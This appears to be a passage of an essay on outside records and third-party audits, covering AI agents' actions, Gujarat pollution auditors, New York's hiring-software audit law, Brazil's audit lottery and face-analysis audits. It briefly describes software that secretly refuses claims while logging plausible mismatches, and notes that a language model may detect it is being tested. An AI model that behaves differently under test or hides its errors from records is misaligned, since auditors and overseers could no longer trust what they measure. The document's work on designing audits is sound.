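| An agent pays an invoice | The bank's record | Who told the agent to pay, and why |
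| An agent sends an email | The recipient's copy | What the agent read before writing it |
| An agent cancels an airline seat | The airline's booking log | Whether the passenger agreed |
| An agent changes a file on its operator's computer | A backup at another company | Changes made and undone between backups |
| Software marks a household as a fraud risk | Usually none | The whole event |

Rivest's adversary is a useful test of these records. Such an adversary might secretly replace the agency's income check with a program that refuses one claim in fifty at random and logs a plausible mismatch. A household with payslips could expose the error and win its money back on appeal, much as a hand count can correct an election. If an agent makes a mistaken payment, the bank's record might reveal the mistake after the recipient has disappeared with the money, which is closer to Rivest's weak form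 of software independence.

The two records also need different sources. If the agency copies the tax office's figure into its own file, the two will match even when the figure is wrong. The household's payslips come from the same payroll as the tax figure, so they may repeat a payroll error. But they can still show that the job ended in December.

Counterparties such as banks and airlines are useful because they have their own reasons to keep good records. But they may not let an outsider see those records, or may keep them for only a few months. If an airline and its customer both use agents from the same supplier, a fault in that supplier's software could affect both logs. Rivest was doubtful even about running voting systems from different vendors side by side, because the result would still depend on software.

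A second record is most likely to be missing when a decision never leaves the institution, as with a secret fraud score. The bank might have a log of any requests for the household's account data, but the log wouldn't show why the software chose the household. If the score only put the claim at the back of the queue, the household would notice only a long wait.

The same difficulty arises when an AI company uses its own agents on its own computers. Every file, message and log may belong to the company, and sending hashes to an outsider protects only what the company recorded. The electricity supplier's meter readings are one record the company doesn't write. They could show roughly how much power a data centre used in a month, but not what the agents did with it.

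## Do auditors report the truth, and does anyone act on it?

An outside record doesn't help much if the person who reads it has a reason to misreport what she finds. Auditors often have such a reason, because the organisation they examine usually chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the pollution regulator tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditors.

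### Buying an audit in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the pollution audit system that the researchers set out to change. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired a private firm, whose staff were supposed to visit in three seasons and sample the waste water and boiler fumes. The firm then sent its report to the plant and the state's pollution board.

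The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, the board recertified them every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The board hardly looked at the reports because it didn't believe them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board ignored them, and lost.

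The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The economists randomly chose 233 for a new four-part system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old one.

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
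- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

To set the pay, the economists scored each pollutant as follows:

Score = (auditor's reading − college's reading) / standard deviation of the colleges' readings

One of the pollutants was biochemical oxygen demand, which is how much oxygen the waste uses up in a river. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the standard deviation was 203. If an auditor wrote down 28 and the college then measured 231, the score would be −1, because the auditor's reading was one standard deviation below the college's. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average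 at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors at those plants didn't know that anyone might check their work.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for soot and dust that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
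| Colleges' readings for soot and dust in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. This resembles Power's complaint about records that people produce for inspection, except that here the inspectors produced them.

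The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and those firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

About six months after the last audit, the economists measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose because the dirtiest plants had made the cuts.

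The board's penalties probably explain this, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

The average difference in pollution is less certain than the result for false reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference from 0.21 to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also followed the plants for only two years, and warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

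### Why the parts can't be separated

Every plant in the new system got every part of the package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. With only 473 plants, testing the parts separately would have produced very imprecise results.

The parts probably wouldn't have worked well on their own anyway. In a simplified version of the economists' reasoning, a false report pays when:

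*G* > *q* × *L*

Here *G* is what the auditor gains from the false report, *q* is the chance of getting caught, and *L* is what the auditor then loses. Under the old system *q* was close to zero, so even a small gain made lying worthwhile. Random assignment and central payment reduce *G*, because the plant can't reward the auditor by hiring them again. Repeat readings raise *q*, and a better fee raises *L* because the auditor's job is worth more. If *q* is 20%, the loss has to be more than five times the gain for the auditor to lose, on average, by lying.

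If the board had raised the fee and changed nothing else, auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. Repeating the readings alone would not have stopped plants from looking for lenient auditors. Random assignment at the old fee would have left auditors unable to afford the measurements.

The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Under the new system, reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Nobody randomised the timing, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

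### What carries over to AI audits

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. So far, AI developers do the same. Even under the new Illinois law, an auditor who owns no shares in the developer may hope to be hired again next year. Gujarat already had rules on auditor qualifications, certification and rotation, but they did little to stop auditors from misreporting.

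The repeat readings seem the easiest part to copy. If an auditor reports the error rate of a benefits agency's software, a second team could rerun a fifth of the tests on a saved copy. If the second team rechecks each audit with a probability of 20%, an auditor who invented the results of ten audits has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them rechecked.

Checking one audit against another works less well for matters of judgment than for measurements, where two honest colleges should get similar numbers from the same outlet. Two honest teams may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and if auditors' pay depended on agreement, they might start guessing what the second team would say.

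Random assignment would also be harder for the most capable AI systems, because few firms can audit them and a new auditor might need months to understand one. For complicated clients, such as companies with large accounts, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time.

Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. The colleges dealt with this by visiting unannounced, but an unannounced test is harder to run on a language model, which may detect that it is being tested.

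### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of applicants the software selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the software gives scores, the auditor uses the share who score above the median. A group's "impact ratio" is its share divided by the highest group's share. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

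American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, though other discrimination laws would apply.

Missing data can also make a ratio misleading. Suppose that 60 more people applied without stating their sex, and the software advanced 10 of them. If all 60 were women, the software advanced 50 of 160 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to about 0.63. This assumption is extreme, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

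The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. An employer that gives the software's score and the interview equal weight isn't covered, so two employers can use the same product and only one has to audit it. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the scores.

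### What a missing report means

Soon after the law took effect, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The students found no report for about 95% of the employers, but they couldn't tell how many of these were breaking the law. Some might not use such software, or might have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Others might still be looking for an auditor, or might have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Some may even have posted a report where no applicant would look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation and so can count only the employers that comply.

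The same problem affects the results that employers did publish. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the impact ratios in these reports were above 0.8. Most hiring software may be reasonably fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad ratio also had a strong reason not to publish it. Local Law 144 capped the fine for one continuing violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

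Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though not all such software falls under the law. As far as the researchers knew, the city kept no public collection of the audits. Some employers and auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

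### The audit of the enforcers

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. In findings published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

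The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. One company could account for several of these. The department hadn't followed its own procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which helps explain why it missed things.

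How the companies were chosen may matter more than the count. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies that had posted audits. The department therefore checked some of the employers most willing to comply and could not have identified any that had published nothing.

Sources disagree about whether the law let the department investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that it did not. Timko and Schmidt, summarizing the Comptroller's audit, wrote that it did, but that the department rarely used this power.

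The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

Relying on complaints works better for some of the other laws that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces. Its *Worker Protection Metrics* record 2,494 complaints, 477 new investigations and $44.4 million in restitution for workers in 2025, but do not list Local Law 144 separately. A delivery worker can see from her bank account that an app has paid her late, whereas a rejected job applicant may not know that software had any part in the decision.

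### What changed in 2026

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the city plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases.

On 1 October, the department and two other city agencies declared that an organisation can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Later that month, the department proposed a rule applying the same principle to consumer protection. A bill called the POWER Act would let individuals and non-profits sue over a broad range of unlawful business practices. Local Law 144 gives job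 seekers no right to sue, but the bill could if it covers hiring software.

The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, which the department has shown it can do. In September the delivery company DoorDash agreed to a $131.5 million settlement over its treatment of delivery workers. WilmerHale adds that DoorDash must also set up a system for workers to send information about their trips directly to the department, which gives investigators a source that the company doesn't control.

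These changes make stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but they don't show that employers have begun to publish more audits. An earlier case is also discouraging. In 2023 the Comptroller recommended changes to how the city governs its own use of AI, and *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that three years later the city had only partly made them.

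Connecticut's law draws on New York's but does not require audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that from October 2027, employers in Connecticut must tell people about the software and the data it uses. If someone sues, courts may consider the employer's bias testing. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the software.

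### Brazil's audit lottery

Audits of Brazilian local governments had a clearer effect. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending federal auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Mayors couldn't choose the auditors or refuse the visit. The auditors published their reports and sent them to prosecutors.

The lottery selected some municipalities more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan measured the effect of an earlier audit by comparing the corruption found in municipalities audited for the second time with that found in municipalities audited for the first. Because the lottery decided which municipalities had already been audited, the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

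A past audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and made legal action against a municipality's officials about 20% more likely. In the economists' model of politicians' choices, most of the fall in corruption seemed to come from officials' greater fear of legal and other consequences outside elections. Ferraz and Finan also found, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), that mayors whose audits revealed corruption did worse at the next election, especially where a local radio station could spread the news.

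An 8% reduction is modest, but it may understate what the programme achieved. Municipalities being audited for the first time also knew that the lottery might pick them, so the comparison leaves out any deterrent effect of the lottery. The figure could also be too high, because officials who had been through one audit might have become better at hiding corruption from the next.

### Naming companies in public

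Companies have also changed their products after audits they never asked for. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test three products that guess a person's gender. All three made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies the results and then published them with the companies' names.

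Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from two companies that the first audit hadn't covered. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports the error rates for women with darker skin.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

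All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. The two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, performed roughly as badly as the original three had at first, which suggests that being named made a difference. This is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos earlier and they might also have been improving. The original three could also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph.

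Amazon disputed the new results and objected that guessing gender isn't the same as recognising a face. In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product, a pause it later extended indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell facial recognition to American police departments without a national law. These decisions came during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it's hard to say how much the audits contributed. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature.

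### What the successes had in common

| Case | Who chose the auditor | Could the examined party avoid the audit? | Who saw the results | Who could respond | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Some plants filed no report | The plant and the board | The board, which hardly looked | 29% of readings falsely compliant |
| Gujarat, new system | The economists, at random | Some plants filed no report | The plant and the board | The board, with reports it could believe | False compliance down about 80%; less pollution |
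| Brazil | The federal government | No | The public and prosecutors | Prosecutors, courts and voters | Corruption down about 8% |
| Face analysis | The researchers appointed themselves | Not easily, since the products were on sale | The public | Customers and the press | Large falls in errors at the companies named |
| New York City | The employer | Yes, by deciding that the law didn't cover its software | Anyone who could find the report | The city, which waited for complaints | Few reports; effect on discrimination unknown |

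In all three successes, someone other than the audited party chose the auditor. The five cases differ in too many ways to prove that this was decisive, but the Gujarat experiment comes close to proving it for one industry, because the same audit firms reported differently when someone other than the plants hired them.

Publishing audit reports seems to matter less than one might expect. Gujarat's reports went only to the plant and the board, and pollution still fell. New York's law relied heavily on publication, but applicants had trouble finding the reports and the city rarely read them. The face-analysis audits worked without any official penalty, probably because the companies, unlike a benefits agency, could lose customers.

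About 30% of Gujarat's eligible plants filed no report in a given year, usually because they said the rules didn't apply to them, and the new system didn't clearly change that. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that didn't file. This is a good reason not to judge hiring software by the audits that employers choose to publish, though it doesn't show that New York employers with bad impact ratios also avoid reporting.

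The city could reduce this uncertainty fairly cheaply by requiring every employer to register its hiring software, including software the employer thinks the law doesn't cover, and to report how much weight it gives the output. Some employers would lie about the weight, but the department could pick registered employers at random and ask them to demonstrate their software. It has already agreed to request demonstrations where appropriate.
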